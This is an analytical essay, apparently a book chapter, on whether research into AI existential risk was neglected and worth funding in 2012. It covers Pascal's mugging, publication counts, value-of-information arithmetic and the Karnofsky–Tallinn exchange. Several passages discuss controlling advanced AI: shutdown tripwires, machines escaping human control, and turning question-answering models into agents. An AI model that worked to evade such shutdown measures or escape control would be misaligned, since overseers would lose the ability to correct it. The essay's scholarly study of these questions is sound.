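Ord and colleagues gave a good answer to the pencil example. Nobody can think of a plausible way for dropping a pencil to end the world, so not dropping it is just as likely to do so. The two tiny risks cancel out, leaving no reason to prefer either choice. A danger deserves attention only if there is some reason to think that one choice is riskier than the other, which usually requires a credible account of how the disaster would happen.

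Good's intelligence explosion and Price's furniture factory were the beginnings of such an account for AI. Many specialists doubted these explanations, and each step was open to question, but critics could examine them. This makes AI more like the lion than the dragon. But the risks do not balance as neatly as with the pencil, because refusing to build advanced AI has its own dangers. It might, for example, leave people without a machine that could have stopped a plague.

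A credible mechanism for a disaster is a reason to investigate, but not yet a reason to be afraid. Physicists had a credible mechanism for a disaster involving strange matter, and they found good evidence that it posed no danger. Someone who worries about a disaster should be able to say what would show that the worry was mistaken. In 2012 this was much harder for AI than for colliders, because there was no natural equivalent of the cosmic ray collisions that physicists could use as evidence.

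### Pascal's mugging

A credible mechanism does not protect people from being misled by very large numbers. In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagined a mugger who has forgotten his weapon and tries to persuade the philosopher Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising to bring back something far more valuable. Pascal does not believe him, but he always chooses the option with the highest expected value, and he values days of happy life in proportion to their number, without limit. The mugger can therefore persuade him by promising enough of them. If Pascal gives him one chance in a quadrillion of keeping his word, a promise of a thousand quadrillion happy days has an expected value of 1,000 happy days, which is worth much more than a wallet.

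Nearly everyone thinks that Pascal should keep his money, but philosophers disagree about why. He could limit how good an outcome can be, as Nordhaus wanted to limit how bad ruin can be. He could treat small enough probabilities as zero, though he would then have to choose a threshold. He could also reply that keeping the wallet has its own tiny chances of an enormous reward, perhaps from a different stranger, much like the answer about the pencil. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022), a sequel to the story, a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own estimates of expected value, and the two discuss how far this would help.

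Critics often say that concern about existential risk is a mugging of this kind. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour 2021) makes the charge harder to dismiss. Its mugger asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. He relies on research about humanity's long-term potential and on the minute but realistic chance that an everyday action will affect it, and he claims no magical powers. Bostrom's arithmetic, in which cutting risk by a millionth of a percentage point saves 100 million lives in expectation, has the same structure as the mugger's offer.

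Price replied in 2023 that the objection does not apply to AI, because the claimed probabilities of disaster are "very far from tiny". This is a good reply if the claims are credible. The founders could not have made it as easily in 2012, because they also held that nobody could estimate the probability. But the two positions are consistent, since a person can think that a risk is almost certainly above one in a million without knowing whether it is 0.1 or 10 per cent. At those levels, the deaths of people alive today are enough to justify concern, and nobody needs to multiply a tiny probability by 10¹⁶ future lives.

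Tallinn's argument that any probability above zero is enough cannot be defended this way, because the mugger's promise also has a probability above zero. Even if the risk is large, one donor or researcher may have only a tiny chance of affecting it. Someone who gave money because of that chance alone would be in much the same position as Pascal.

### The precautionary principle

The founders' argument resembles the precautionary principle, which is common in environmental law. Governments endorsed a weak form of the principle at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. It holds that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Few people object to this form, which is close to saying that ignorance is no reason to feel reassured. The strong form forbids an activity until somebody has shown that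 it is safe.

The usual objection to the strong form of the precautionary principle is that it can forbid every option. Nobody can show that building advanced AI is safe, but nobody can show that doing without it is safe either, because people might need it to cure diseases or prevent some other catastrophe. Applied consistently, the principle forbids both. People who get a definite answer from it usually consider the dangers of only one choice.

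Price discussed a version of this objection. When the engineers who made the shuttle's booster rockets warned that it was too cold to launch Challenger, a NASA manager asked whether they wanted him to wait until April. Price imagined a critic of his rule asking, "When do you want us to launch – never?" He thought the question was reasonable and answered that decision-makers have to rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern. This answer works better for rockets than for AI. The engineers had designed the part that failed, whereas nobody in 2012 had designed an AGI, and leading AI researchers were divided.

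The founders avoided most of the difficulty because they asked only for a research centre, and studying a danger does not prevent anyone from building AI or using it to cure diseases. Price's later comparison with airlines is more demanding, because it would forbid any AI system with more than a one in ten million chance of causing extinction. Suppose the chance that a plague will wipe out humanity this century is one in 10,000, and that an AI system would halve it but has a one in a million chance of causing extinction itself. Price's rule would forbid the system, even though building it would cut the total risk from 100 in a million to about 51 in a million.

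## How little research there was, and why

The founders wrote that extinction-level risks needed far more investigation than they were getting, but gave no figures for the existing research. Others have tried to measure it by counting papers, staff and money. Even if the count is low, whether people were wrong to leave the subject alone also depends on their reasons.

### Dung beetles and human extinction

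Bostrom made the best-known count in August 2012, using Scopus, a large database of academic papers. His bar chart shows about 900 papers for "dung beetle" and fewer than 50 for "human extinction", and also includes "Star Trek" and "zinc oxalate" for comparison. He found it "striking" that extinction got so little academic attention. An earlier version of the comparison covered all beetles. A Google Scholar search for Coleoptera, their scientific name, gave 245,000 results, compared with fewer than 1,200 for "human extinction".

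After the news site Vox repeated the claim about dung beetles, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who want to do as much good as they can, checked it. The post, *Are there more papers on dung beetles than human extinction?*, reports Google Scholar searches from February 2019. Two humanities scholars, Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods, repeated Bostrom's search of Scopus in March 2020 and reported it in *Endgame Philosophy* (2021).

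| Count | Database | Dung beetles | Human extinction | Beetle papers per extinction paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, August 2012 | Scopus | About 900 | Under 50 | At least 18 |
| Effective Altruism Forum, February 2019 | Google Scholar, since 2018 | 1,830 | 449 | 4 |
| The same, adding "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" | Google Scholar, since 2018 | 1,830 | 940 | 2 |
| Schuster and Woods, March 2020 | Scopus | 2,103 | 100 | 21 |

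The ratio depends heavily on where people search and which terms they use. Scopus normally looks for a phrase in titles, abstracts and keywords, whereas Google Scholar searches whole texts and so finds papers that mention extinction only in passing. When the forum contributor added asteroid detection, supervolcanoes and gamma-ray bursts to the search, the total for extinction rose to 1,180. Leaving out works that Google Scholar listed only because other papers cited them then cut the beetle total to 1,080, which put extinction ahead. But in a sample of the results, all the beetle papers were about beetles, while many of the others had nothing to do with human extinction. The contributor concluded that there was still more research on beetles.

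The oddest result came from JSTOR, an archive mainly of the humanities and social sciences, where Schuster and Woods found 66,809 items for "human extinction", more than the 43,926 for "genocide". The search probably returned anything that contained both "human" and "extinction", however far apart, since "existential risk" produced only a little over 100 results.

The two Scopus searches are the easiest to compare because they used the same database and phrases. The number of papers on human extinction at least doubled between 2012 and 2020, but only to 100, and the number on dung beetles also more than doubled.

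### What a search for extinction leaves out

Schuster and Woods think Bostrom found so little research because he defined the subject so narrowly. Under his definition, genocide is a local disaster, and the world wars, slavery and the Black Death don't qualify either, because humanity survived them. A search for "human extinction" therefore misses a huge amount of research on mass death. They found 7,166 papers on genocide in Scopus, and they report similarly large literatures on nuclear war, pandemics and engineered bioweapons. They also argue that people who study existential risk have ignored decades of work on how genocides happen and how to prevent them.

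They are right that the count misleads on nuclear war and pandemics. Bostrom had admitted in a footnote that a great deal of academic literature dealt with individual risks. But he claimed that studies of extinction as such were rare, and he could cite only four examples.

Genocide is a weaker case. Research on how some people come to destroy others is at least as important as anything in Bostrom's chart, but it doesn't address whether a machine could escape human control, so a large literature on genocide doesn't make up for a small one on AI risk. Genocide research can still help with related questions. Schuster and Woods quote the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte, who points out that Indigenous peoples have already lived through the ecosystem collapse, economic crash and forced relocation that others now dread. How they survived is evidence about whether the survivors of a global catastrophe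 could rebuild, and Parfit's comparison of the two nuclear wars depends on whether they could.

The objection also shows that the founders' claim was truer of some of the four dangers on their list than of others. Climate science was already a large field in 2012. In *The overlooked risks that threaten our world*, an interview published in 2014, Rees made the narrower complaint that people fixated on the middle projections for warming when they should worry more about the smallish chance of extreme warming.

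### Four salaries

None of these searches measures research on AI. Someone working on how to give a machine acceptable goals has no need to write "human extinction" in an abstract, and most papers that contain the phrase are about something else. Counting the people and money involved gives a better idea of how much research there was in 2012.

Muehlhauser, who by then ran the Singularity Institute, called it the largest organization devoted to making smarter-than-human AI safe, but it was tiny. In a 2011 interview with the charity evaluator GiveWell, the institute listed four full-time employees, whose salaries came to $226,000. A programme for visiting fellows cost about $15,000 a month, and total spending was around $500,000 a year.

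Only part of this paid for research. One of the four employees was the chief operating officer, and the institute listed "evangelism" among its activities, which meant trying to interest people who might later join a research team. In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), Muehlhauser announced that it had enough supporters to "pivot to research" and would spend a much larger share of its money on research from 2013. It had published more than 30 research papers by then. MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013), issued under the institute's new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that the budget had nearly doubled between 2009 and 2011, and that selling its annual conference had brought in a sizable sum for research.

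FHI was the other obvious place to look for such work. Counting all its researchers would exaggerate how many people were working on AI, because they also wrote about particle colliders, volcanoes and the ethics of very large numbers.

This way of counting, much like Bostrom's, leaves out related work. Computer scientists had worked for decades on proving that programs do what their designers intend, and on keeping intruders out of computers. Almost none of them were thinking about superintelligence, but some of their methods might help to control it. The 2009 AAAI panel alone had about six times as many members as the Singularity Institute had full-time employees, though the panel considered the loss of control for only some months and alongside other work. The founders were plainly right, however, that very few people were being paid to study the narrower question of how to keep a machine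 safe once it was cleverer than its makers.

Spending has since grown. A 2024 tax filing published by ProPublica, apparently that of the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns about AI and funds research on it, shows expenses of $17.4 million. That is about 35 times what the Singularity Institute was spending in 2011, before adjusting for inflation. The total isn't a measure of research spending, since the institute also campaigns and only about $2.8 million went on salaries. The comparison also leaves out the growth of AI as a whole. If spending on the rest of the field grew a hundredfold while spending on safety grew 35-fold, safety's share would fall by almost two-thirds.

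Public attention changed more obviously than research did. In 2023 *Nature*, one of the world's leading scientific journals, published an editorial against doomsday talk. Price chose to answer it because the journal had a "bigger pulpit" in science policy, and because he preferred criticizing an institution to criticizing named individuals. The editorial's call for less discussion shows that people were no longer ignoring the subject, though discussing it is not the same as researching it.

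### A poor reputation

Price thought the subject was neglected because it sounded disreputable. When he mentioned this to Rees in one of the conversations that led to CSER, Rees agreed and said this was why the project mattered, since serious risks might not be getting attention. Price (2022) writes in *Risk and Scientific Reputation* that they hoped the reputations of Cambridge and their supporters would make neglected risks respectable enough for somebody to find out which needed attention and which "could safely be left on the sidelines".

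In 2015 CSER won money from the Templeton World Charity Foundation to study extreme technological risk, and one of the five projects was about reputation in science. In its application, CSER compared the search for dangers to fishing with a wide net. Scientists tend to work within accepted ideas and to shun people who don't. They usually sort the good unconventional ideas from the bad ones eventually, but for an extreme risk that might be too late.

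Price used a medical example to show the harm that delay can do. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren were ridiculed for their discovery that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers, which later won them a Nobel prize. Patients would presumably have had better treatment sooner if other doctors had listened. If the two men had been warning about a new route to a pandemic, millions of lives might have depended on whether people took them seriously.

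Price's main example was cold fusion, a strange choice for his purpose. In 1989 Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons claimed to have produced nuclear reactions at close to room temperature. Other scientists failed to repeat the experiment, and the field became known for bad science. Price argues that a failed replication is only a provisional reason to reject a result, so later positive results should have interested physicists. Most refused to look at them because anyone who took cold fusion seriously risked looking foolish. He calls this a reputation trap, in which people outside the field are afraid to go near it and people inside can't argue their way out because nobody respectable will listen.

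In 2011 Andrea Rossi, an Italian engineer with a chequered past, claimed to have a working cold fusion reactor, and a team of respected physicists reported particles that travelled faster than light. Price bet a physicist friend a dinner on the two claims. The friend thought the physicists' claim was less unlikely because of who had made it, while Price favoured Rossi's because it would not overturn a basic principle of physics. The physicists' result turned out to come from a loose optical cable, so their reputation had been a poor guide. By late 2015 Price had become hopeful of winning the bet.

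When he published the story in the magazine *Aeon*, *Cold fusion back in the spotlight (courtesy of Templeton)* (2015), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, pointed out that he was a philosopher and not a physicist. This affects how far anyone should trust his reading of the experiments, but it doesn't answer his argument about why physicists refused to look. Since then nobody has shown that Rossi's reactor works, and a team funded by Google searched for cold fusion and reported in 2019 that it had found no evidence of it.

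Scientists' disdain was a harmful mistake in the case of ulcers but, as far as anyone can tell, not in the case of cold fusion. Price accepts that later work never vindicates most fringe proposals. If he is right about reputation traps, scientists' neglect of a danger is poor evidence that they examined it and found nothing. That removes one reason to think the danger is small, but it isn't a reason to think the danger is large.

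A contributor to *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that most machine learning researchers have never estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe. They are cautious about what they believe and tend to filter out hypotheses that seem to have little evidence behind them. On this account, the lack of research came from ordinary scientific caution rather than fear of ridicule. Such caution may be a poor way to decide which dangers to investigate, even though it works well for deciding what to believe.

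If reputation was the obstacle, researchers should have taken an interest once famous people did, even with no new evidence, whereas if the obstacle was a lack of evidence, they should have done so when the machines got better. Selman's recollection supports the evidence explanation, since he thought AI researchers had become more concerned mainly because machine perception had begun to work. But Stephen Hawking and other famous scientists were publicly supporting the cause in the same years, so it is hard to separate the two effects.

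### Denial and bias

Rees made a harsher accusation in March 2013, in an editorial for the journal *Science*. In the extract on CSER's website, *Denial of Catastrophic Risks* (2013), he complained that people in rich countries "fret too much about minor hazards of everyday life", such as air crashes, possible carcinogens in food and low doses of radiation. He wanted them to worry more about events that had never happened but could devastate the world if they happened once. The following year he said in an interview that governments and corporations were "in denial" about such risks, and compared them to a householder tempted to skip the insurance premium.

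The word "denial" fits some of Rees's examples much better than others. A person in denial has good evidence and refuses to accept it. Governments had such evidence about pandemics, yet even rich countries were unprepared for Covid-19. Rees repeated the charge in 2021, in *How easy would it be to snuff out humanity?*, blaming politicians and voters who think locally and play down global or distant problems. But nobody in 2013 had comparable evidence about AI, so people could hardly be in denial about it. The founders' whole case was that the danger was hard to assess.

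Covid-19 is also an awkward example for the founders because scientists had studied pandemics for generations, and governments still failed to prepare. Rees observed that politicians were likewise slow to act on climate change even though the science was well established. His accusation is mostly that leaders ignore research, which more research would not fix. More research would help when nobody has thought of a danger, a failure he illustrated with the attacks of 11 September 2001. Before then hardly anyone had thought about people flying airliners into buildings, so a student's odd behaviour at a flying school meant nothing to those who saw it. Once somebody has described a danger, others can recognize the signs. This is why Rees wanted CSER to draw up a register of new risks and separate the ones worth thinking about from science fiction.

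Psychologists have offered reasons why people might underrate a disaster without denying it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Singularity Institute, collected many of them in a 2008 chapter on biases that affect judgements of global risks. One is insensitivity to scale. In an American survey he describes, people said they would pay an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. If people react similarly to human deaths, they won't feel that extinction is much worse than a smaller disaster. Yudkowsky also thought that extinction put people into a different frame of mind. In a passage that Bostrom quotes, Yudkowsky says that people who would never dream of hurting a child hear about an existential risk and reply, "Well, maybe the human species doesn't really deserve to survive".

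Other biases make people overestimate the danger. People find a detailed story more believable than a vague one, although each added detail makes it less likely to be true, and the story of a machine takeover is detailed. Films have also made it easy to imagine. Schuster and Woods complain that Bostrom sees biases that make people underestimate some existential risks and others that make them overestimate them, which suggests that people will always err in one direction or the other. The complaint is fair. These biases are a good reason to distrust casual opinions about AI, including alarmed ones, but they can't explain why people underrated the danger until someone shows independently that they did.

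### Nobody's subject and nobody's job

The forum contributor who did the recount thought the real lesson of the comparison was that dung beetles are easier to start researching than human extinction. A student can take some traps, follow a professor to the nearest national park and start collecting beetles. *Are there more papers on dung beetles than human extinction?* describes extinction as a subject with few classes, few published lists of open questions and few reliable methods, so most people would struggle to contribute even if they wanted to.

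Bostrom similarly argued that the biggest risks cut across many disciplines and do not suit the standard methods of any of them. He feared that extra money would go to minor risks that established researchers already knew how to study, while machine superintelligence stayed neglected because studying it would require them to change direction. He also thought the late start was partly understandable, since many of the key ideas were new. That is less true of AI than of existential risk in general, because Turing had talked in 1951 about machines taking control.

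Of all the explanations, the lack of known methods best justifies the researchers who stayed away. A researcher who sees no way to make progress on a problem is right to work on something else, however important the problem is. But methods don't appear until somebody tries to develop them, and a young academic who spends five years trying may have nothing to publish. So universities could be wrong to neglect a subject even though each researcher chose sensibly.

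Economists would add that preventing extinction was unprofitable. Safety from extinction is a public good, meaning that everybody benefits whether or not they helped to pay, and one person's benefit leaves no less for anyone else. Markets usually supply too little of such goods. Governments also have a reason not to fund them, since each country gains most if somebody else pays. Suppose a billion-dollar programme would cut the risk of extinction by one in a million. It would save an expected 7,000 of the people alive in 2012, at about $143,000 each. If the United States paid and counted only its own population of about 314 million, the cost would be $3.2 million a life, which is still less than the $7 million that Posner used. If Estonia, Tallinn's home country, paid, it would save an expected one or two of its own citizens, at more than $700 million each.

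Bostrom argues that the problem is worse than with most public goods, because most of those who would benefit haven't been born. The quadrillions of people who might live in the future would pay astronomical sums for a little more safety now, but they have no way to. Even a world government would receive only a small part of the benefit. This argument, like his astronomical numbers, depends on counting future people, but the Estonian example doesn't.

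Still, the lack of a market can't explain why academics published so little on extinction, since academics don't usually depend on markets. Knowledge about dung beetles is a public good too, and universities and governments pay for plenty of it. Governments also pay astronomers to track asteroids, although the whole world benefits.

Financial incentives help explain why companies did so little. A firm that builds a more capable AI system keeps the profit but bears only a small part of the loss if the system kills everyone. It has some reason to make today's systems controllable, since customers want that, but much less reason to study dangers that none of its current products pose. In 2012, CSER's founders were worried only about AI dangers of this second kind. Price and Connelly (now CSER's director) ask who is responsible for making sure that people attend to unlikely disasters. In 2012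 nobody had that responsibility for AI, though the two say it sometimes falls to one person, such as a ship's captain deciding whether to slow down.

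## Whether research would be worth its cost

A danger can be grave and neglected even if research on it would be useless. Bostrom mentions the possibility that a change in empty space began in a remote galaxy a billion years ago and is spreading towards us at close to the speed of light. It would kill everyone, but paying people to prevent it would waste money, because nobody would see it coming and nobody could stop it if they did. To justify a research centre, the founders had to show that studying AI could be useful.

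In the University of Cambridge's announcement, Price suggested investing only "a little of our intellectual resources" in making good outcomes more likely. Bostrom went further, writing that perhaps the most cost-effective way to reduce existential risks was to fund analysis of a wide range of them and of ways to reduce them. In a 2015 *Scientific American* interview, "Meet the Co-Founder of an Apocalypse Think Tank", Rees said that CSER would have justified its cost if it cut the probability of catastrophe by "one part in a million".

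### One part in a million

If Rees meant that the probability of everyone dying would fall by one in a million, the gain is about 7,000 expected lives, counting only people alive in 2012. A centre that cost $10 million over its lifetime would then save each life for about $1,400, which few charities can match. He may instead have meant that the probability would fall by a millionth of its current value. If that value is 1 per cent, the gain is only 70 expected lives, at about $143,000 each, which is still less than rich governments often pay to save a life.

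On either reading, Rees set CSER a goal that would be easy to achieve, but he gave no reason to think that the centre would achieve it. Nobody could check afterwards whether it had, because no experiment can show that the risk of extinction has fallen from 1 per cent to 0.9999 per cent. A charity that gives out mosquito nets, by contrast, can count how many children die of malaria with and without them. Donors to CSER therefore have to judge the steps by which its research is supposed to help.

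*Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014), a policy brief from the Future of Humanity Institute with a co-author from CSER, gives a larger figure that also leaves out how much research would reduce the risk. The world produced about $70 trillion of goods and services a year, so at a discount rate of 3 per cent all future production was worth more than $2,000 trillion. The brief assumes a 10 per cent chance, spread evenly over a century, of a catastrophe that destroys a tenth of this value. Insurance against it would be worth at least $200 billion a year. That is the value of removing the whole risk, so research that removed a hundredth of it would be worth $2 billion a year.

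### What it is worth to know

Research might find ways to make AI safe, and it might also show how large the danger is. Knowing the size of the danger prevents deaths only if someone acts differently because of it. The value of the information is therefore how much better the expected result is if people choose after learning it rather than now.

Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100 units. Someone has a credence of 0.9 that its probability is 0.1 per cent, and a credence of 0.1 that it is 10 per cent, so the average probability is 1.09 per cent. A precaution costs 1 unit and halves the risk.

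| | If the risk is 0.1% | If the risk is 10% | Average, weighted by credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss that the precaution prevents | 0.05 | 5 | 0.545 |
| Net gain from buying the precaution at once | −0.95 | 4 | −0.455 |
| Net gain from doing perfect research first | 0 | 4 | 0.4 |

Without research, the precaution is not worth buying, because it costs 1 unit and prevents an expected loss of only 0.545 units. Perfect research would show which of the two possible risks is the real one. If it is the small one, people don't buy the precaution, just as they wouldn't have without the research. If it is the large one, which has a one in ten chance, they buy the precaution and gain 4 units after paying for it. The research is therefore worth 0.4 units. If people had known from the start that the risk was exactly 1.09 per cent, research into its size would have been worth nothing, although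 the expected loss would have been the same.

This is the most useful way to read the founders' sentence about how hard the risks are to assess. Not knowing whether a risk is tiny or large makes research valuable even when the average risk is too low to justify a precaution. Rees described that kind of doubt in his interview. He said some AI experts thought that human-level AI with goals of its own could arrive before the middle of the century. Others thought this very remote and would rather worry about "dumb" autonomous robots such as military drones. He hoped CSER would help build a firmer consensus on which risks were real. In the example, though, a consensus is worth 0.4 units only if it is correct.

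Real research is imperfect, which lowers its value. If a study raises the alarm in 80 per cent of the cases where the risk is large, but also in 10 per cent of the cases where it is small, its value falls to about 0.23. If it raises the alarm in half of the cases where the risk is small, its value is zero, because even after an alarm the precaution would cost 1 and prevent an expected loss of only about 0.8. If there is an even chance that a perfect answer will arrive too late to buy the precaution, the answer is worth 0.2. If the precaution costs 6 units, nobody should buy it whatever the research finds, so the research is worth nothing.

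Research on the size of the danger from AI was worth paying for in 2012 only if people could get reasonably reliable answers in time and act differently because of them.

### Karnofsky and the Singularity Institute

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, raised the most thorough doubts. In May 2011 he called Tallinn, who was donating to the Singularity Institute, to ask whether its work was useful. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) edited a transcript of the call and the emails that followed.

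Tallinn thought the institute's most important contribution was pointing out the problem. He also wanted it to develop tools, such as hidden "tripwires" that would shut a machine down if it began behaving abnormally. Karnofsky said this seemed like trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use, or even before anyone had invented the computer. Tallinn answered that he put the chance of dying in an AGI disaster "in double digits", meaning at least 10 per cent. He compared himself to someone with a terminal disease, for whom starting at a bad time is much better than doing nothing.

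A dying patient has good reason to try an unproven treatment. But some treatments are useless and others are harmful, and money spent on one can't be spent on another. The stakes affect how much a successful treatment would be worth, but not whether it will succeed.

Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was also on the call. When Tallinn said it was as though they were trying to defuse a bomb, Amodei replied that there might be no bomb, or that it might look very different from what they expected. He said the actions they associated with defusing it might even be the ones most likely to set it off. He also suggested that a company such as Google or Facebook might soon change everyone's opinion about the nature of intelligent systems. Tallinn thought this unlikely, except possibly in Google's case. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the type of neural network that today's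 language models use.

In May 2012, the month before CSER's website went live, Karnofsky published a long assessment explaining why GiveWell would not recommend the institute. He accepted that reducing the risk of global catastrophe was a promising cause, but he objected to the research.

The institute hoped to work out a theory of "Friendliness", which would let programmers give an AGI goals compatible with what humans want. Karnofsky imagined that it had done so and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument. He still put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent if somebody then switched the machine on, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. He quoted a comparison with cryptography, where researchers have tried for decades to prove that their systems are secure and still discover that a proof is wrong or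 rests on the wrong definition of security.

Karnofsky also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of program. Google Maps calculates the best route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to follow it. He called this kind of program a tool, and he called a program that carries out its own plans an agent. He argued that an AGI that only displayed its plans would be far safer and could help people work out how to make an agent safe. It might help so much that all the earlier theory would become pointless.

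Finally, he doubted that the future would be enough like the institute's picture of it for the theory to apply. Ordinary AI programs might improve enough to help people understand the whole problem much better. Or programmers might find no practical difference between making a machine intelligent and making it helpful. They already judged Siri's intelligence by how well it served its users. He put the chance at over 90 per cent that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would come to seem nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant.

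Karnofsky also doubted that the institute was competent. Somebody had stolen $118,803 from it in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget. He had urged it to test itself by producing something commercially useful, such as translation software. Tallinn had replied that nobody demands by-products from the search for a cure. Supporters told Karnofsky that the goal was important enough to justify donating even if success was very unlikely. He rejected this argument as a form of Pascal's mugging, and noted that leading figures at the institute rejected it too.

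Muehlhauser, the institute's director, read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had never clearly answered. In its full reply, the institute said that it did not want to rely on a single theory. It wanted to train specialists who could tell which lines of research were likely to stay relevant as AI changed. It also argued that tools are less safe than they sound. If a program recommends a DNA sequence as a cure for cancer, people may be unable to check the reasoning and have to trust the answer. Much software also acts without human approval because waiting for it would be too slow, as when a car's computer changes the fuel mixture.

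Tallinn had made a similar point by email in 2011. He wrote that a machine that only answered questions would be unstable, because somebody could attach a trivial "master" program that queried it for what to do and then did it. Karnofsky thought that connecting Google Maps to a car's controls was neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person. Many engineers have since chosen to work on self-driving cars. AI companies have also turned language models, which at first only produced text, into agents by much the method Tallinn described, in which a simple program repeatedly prompts the model for the next step and carries it out.

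Karnofsky was closer to right about theory. Developers train a machine partly on people's ratings of its answers, rather than proving that its goals are Friendly, so they pursue intelligence and helpfulness largely together. This does not guarantee that the machine is safe.

If research has a 90 per cent chance of proving irrelevant, as he objected, the value of perfect research in the worked example falls from 0.4 units to 0.04. That might still exceed the cost of a few salaries, so this objection does not by itself rule out funding the research. His more serious objection was that if the institute's work had any effect, it would increase the danger by encouraging people to build agents. Someone who thinks that research is as likely to do harm as good, and in equal amounts, should pay nothing for it, however high the stakes.

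These criticisms apply less to CSER. Its founders wanted people from many disciplines to study several dangers, and did not plan to build an AGI or perfect one theory of how to control it. This breadth made them less dependent on a single guess about the future, but it also made it harder for donors to hold them accountable, because almost any paper on a frightening subject would count as part of the work.

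Karnofsky later changed his mind. In May 2016 he wrote *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* for Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, and judged that the amount of work on the subject was "well short of what it productively could be". That September, *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky 2016) listed AI risk first. He had assumed that AI experts had strong reasons for being unconcerned, and thought the difference between tools and agents might be one of them. Getting to know the experts better helped persuade him otherwise.

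By July 2025 Karnofsky worked at Anthropic. 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* lists ways he thinks a leading AI company can reduce risk. It can develop cheap safety measures for other companies to copy, try out policies that regulators might later impose, and collect data on what advanced AI can do. His change of mind is impressive because he had read nearly everything the institute published and rejected it before he went to work on the problem himself. But his examples depend on having advanced AI, which nobody had in 2012, so his change of mind is better evidence that research was useful by 2025 than that he was wrong to call it premature in 2012.

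### Studying machines that did not exist

Andrew Ng, a member of the 2009 AAAI panel, gave the objection its most famous form in 2015, when he said that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. The comparison implies that the problem is remote and that people will have time to deal with it when it appears. A Mars colony would take generations to fill up and its inhabitants would notice, but people might not have that much time with AI if Good was right about an intelligence explosion. The computer scientist Stuart Russell answered that a better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. Russell's comparison fits companies that are trying to build AGI, as Google-owned DeepMind already was in 2015.

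*Unprecedented Technological Risks* uses nuclear weapons to show how little time governments may have to prepare. The United States bombed Hiroshima only six years after Einstein first warned President Roosevelt that such a weapon might be possible. The brief argues that governments may be too late if they wait until a technology is about to arrive. But it concedes that many of the risks are too unknown, and some too distant, for anyone to be confident about policies against a specific outcome. So it recommends finding out more, which doesn't require anyone to design a safe machine decades ahead. Governments could pay scientists to report what circumstances would lead to disaster in their own fields, and how much the answer depends on their assumptions. They could also commission an independent review, like the one Nicholas Stern did for the British government on the economics of climate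 change.

Researchers can learn some things about a machine before it exists. In 1936, years before engineers built the first electronic computers, Turing proved that no computer could work out, for every possible program, whether that program would ever stop. He could prove this in advance because his proof covered every machine of that type. Learning about a machine in advance is much harder when the answer depends on the details of a real system and on what people want from it, as the failed proofs in cryptography show. In 2012, therefore, researchers were most likely to make progress on questions that did not depend on how an AGI would work, such as whether intelligence leads to good values, or how rivalry between countries would affect safety. Designing tripwires for a machine of unknown construction was much less likely to succeed.

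Karnofsky's demand for testing conflicts with the brief's warning that people cannot rely on trial and error with these technologies. If both are right, the best time for research is after machines have become advanced enough to study and before they are dangerous enough to do irreversible harm. That period might last for decades or hardly exist, and nobody in 2012 knew which. Karnofsky advised donors to put money aside for existential risk until better organizations appeared. Donors would still have the money in an emergency, but they could not use it to hire researchers with ten years' experience unless people had already been doing the research for that long.

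### The asteroid precedent

Astronomers have shown that studying an unlikely catastrophe can be worthwhile. Rees told Scientific American that it would soon be possible to deflect an asteroid heading for Earth. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid, Dimorphos, and measurably changed its orbit.

Early warning makes an asteroid much easier to deflect. Ignoring the complications of orbits, a push that changes an asteroid's speed by one centimetre per second moves it about 6,300 kilometres off course in 20 years, roughly the radius of the Earth. The same push a month before impact moves it 26 kilometres. Because astronomers have already tracked most of the large asteroids, governments would probably have time to act if one were coming. The search has mostly brought good news so far, which is also useful because it saves people from paying for defences they do not need.

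The asteroid search shows that research on improbable disasters is not always a waste, but it is much weaker evidence that research on AI would have been worthwhile in 2012. Studying asteroids does not change their course, whereas someone who studies how a machine might escape control may also discover how to make it more capable, which may help whoever wants to build one.

### When study delays action

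More research can also be an excuse for not acting on the risk. A government that does not want to restrict a profitable industry can commission a review instead, and a company can point to its safety team while it continues to build advanced AI. If nobody intends to act on the findings, the research has no value as information.

Even when everyone is sincere, it can be a mistake to postpone a minor precaution until research shows exactly how large a danger is. If the precaution in the earlier example had a downside of only 0.1 units, taking it at once would bring an expected gain of 0.445. Doing perfect research first would raise the gain to 0.49, because people could skip the precaution if the risk turned out to be small. But if there were even a one-in-ten chance that the answer would come too late, the gain from waiting would fall to 0.441, less than the gain from acting immediately.

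In 2012, the founders' research in Cambridge was unlikely to delay any precaution against AGI, because no government was about to adopt one. Few people could have said what a sensible precaution would be.

### Buying time in 2026

Critics used to complain that safety research had started too early. In 2011, Amodei doubted that anyone understood the danger from advanced AI well enough to help prevent it. The more common complaint now is that researchers will not finish in time. "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of July 2026, and Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, both call for time for safety work. Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first proposal without waiting for anyone else.

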